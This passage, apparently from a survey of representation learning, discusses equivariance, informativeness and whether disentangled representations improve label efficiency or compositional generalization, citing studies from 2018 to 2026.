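Both studies report that more informative models tend to be less equivariant. The weakness in the representation test may explain part of this trend. In the music study, a probe predicted how much a recording had been stretched in time more accurately from SS-VQ-VAE's structure vector than from TS-DSAE's (squared errors of 0.032 and 0.079). Yet TS-DSAE scored higher on representation equivariance (0.97 to 0.85). Its features would produce this pattern if they barely responded to stretching.

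### Whether disentanglement helps

Informativeness matters to anyone who needs the factor, and whether invariance is desirable depends on the task. The value of disentanglement is less clear, though its supporters expected a readout to need fewer labels if each factor had its own coordinate.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested this on more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, trained with six methods on seven sets of simple images whose factors, such as shape and position, were known. They measured label efficiency by dividing a readout's accuracy with 100 labels by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more label-efficient. The scores correlated with accuracy on some datasets, but they note that the scores may partly measure informativeness.

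They also proved that unlabelled data can't identify a disentangled representation without further assumptions. For any set of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing the distribution of the data. The four-point example has a simple version of this problem. If all four inputs are equally likely, A and C have the same distribution, so the distribution alone can't identify x1 and x2 as the true factors.

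The negative result on labels has limits. The six methods didn't reliably produce disentangled representations, and the random seed often mattered more than the method, so the experiment may have included few well-disentangled representations. The efficiency ratio is also a poor measure by itself, because a representation that gives only chance accuracy at both label counts gets a perfect 1. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), again found that disentanglement doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed, and added that disentanglement metrics don't always agree.

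Some newer results are more favourable to disentanglement. In a synthetic setting, *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) found that classifiers generalised better from small samples with disentangled features than with entangled ones. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that its method kept 89.0% of its 10,000-label accuracy with 100 labels, compared with 86.3% for a rival. But both methods disentangle, so the difference could have causes other than disentanglement, and the comparison relies on the same kind of ratio.

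Separating properties in a representation may help a model recognise new combinations of familiar ones. *FlowComposer* (2026) studied models that must name attribute-object pairs absent from their training data. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects lowered scores on every dataset, even though the separation was imperfect and sometimes discarded useful cues.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a theoretical reason. Suppose that linear readouts trained on some combinations of concepts must work on all of them, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from. For concepts with two values each, they prove that the features must then be a sum of one vector per concept,

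$$z = \sum_i u_{i,c_i}$$

where c_i is the value of concept i, and that the directions for different concepts must be at right angles. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders have this structure in part, and those with more of it tend to do better on unseen combinations.

This is compatible with the negative result from 2018. The directions in the theorem can point anywhere in feature space, whereas many disentanglement metrics reward a representation for aligning each factor with a single coordinate. Rotating the features would ruin that alignment without changing what a linear probe can do. The two studies also tested different benefits, learning from fewer labels and handling new combinations. Evaluators can test directly how well a probe handles new combinations by leaving some out of its training set. This requires labels for each concept but no way to manipulate the images.
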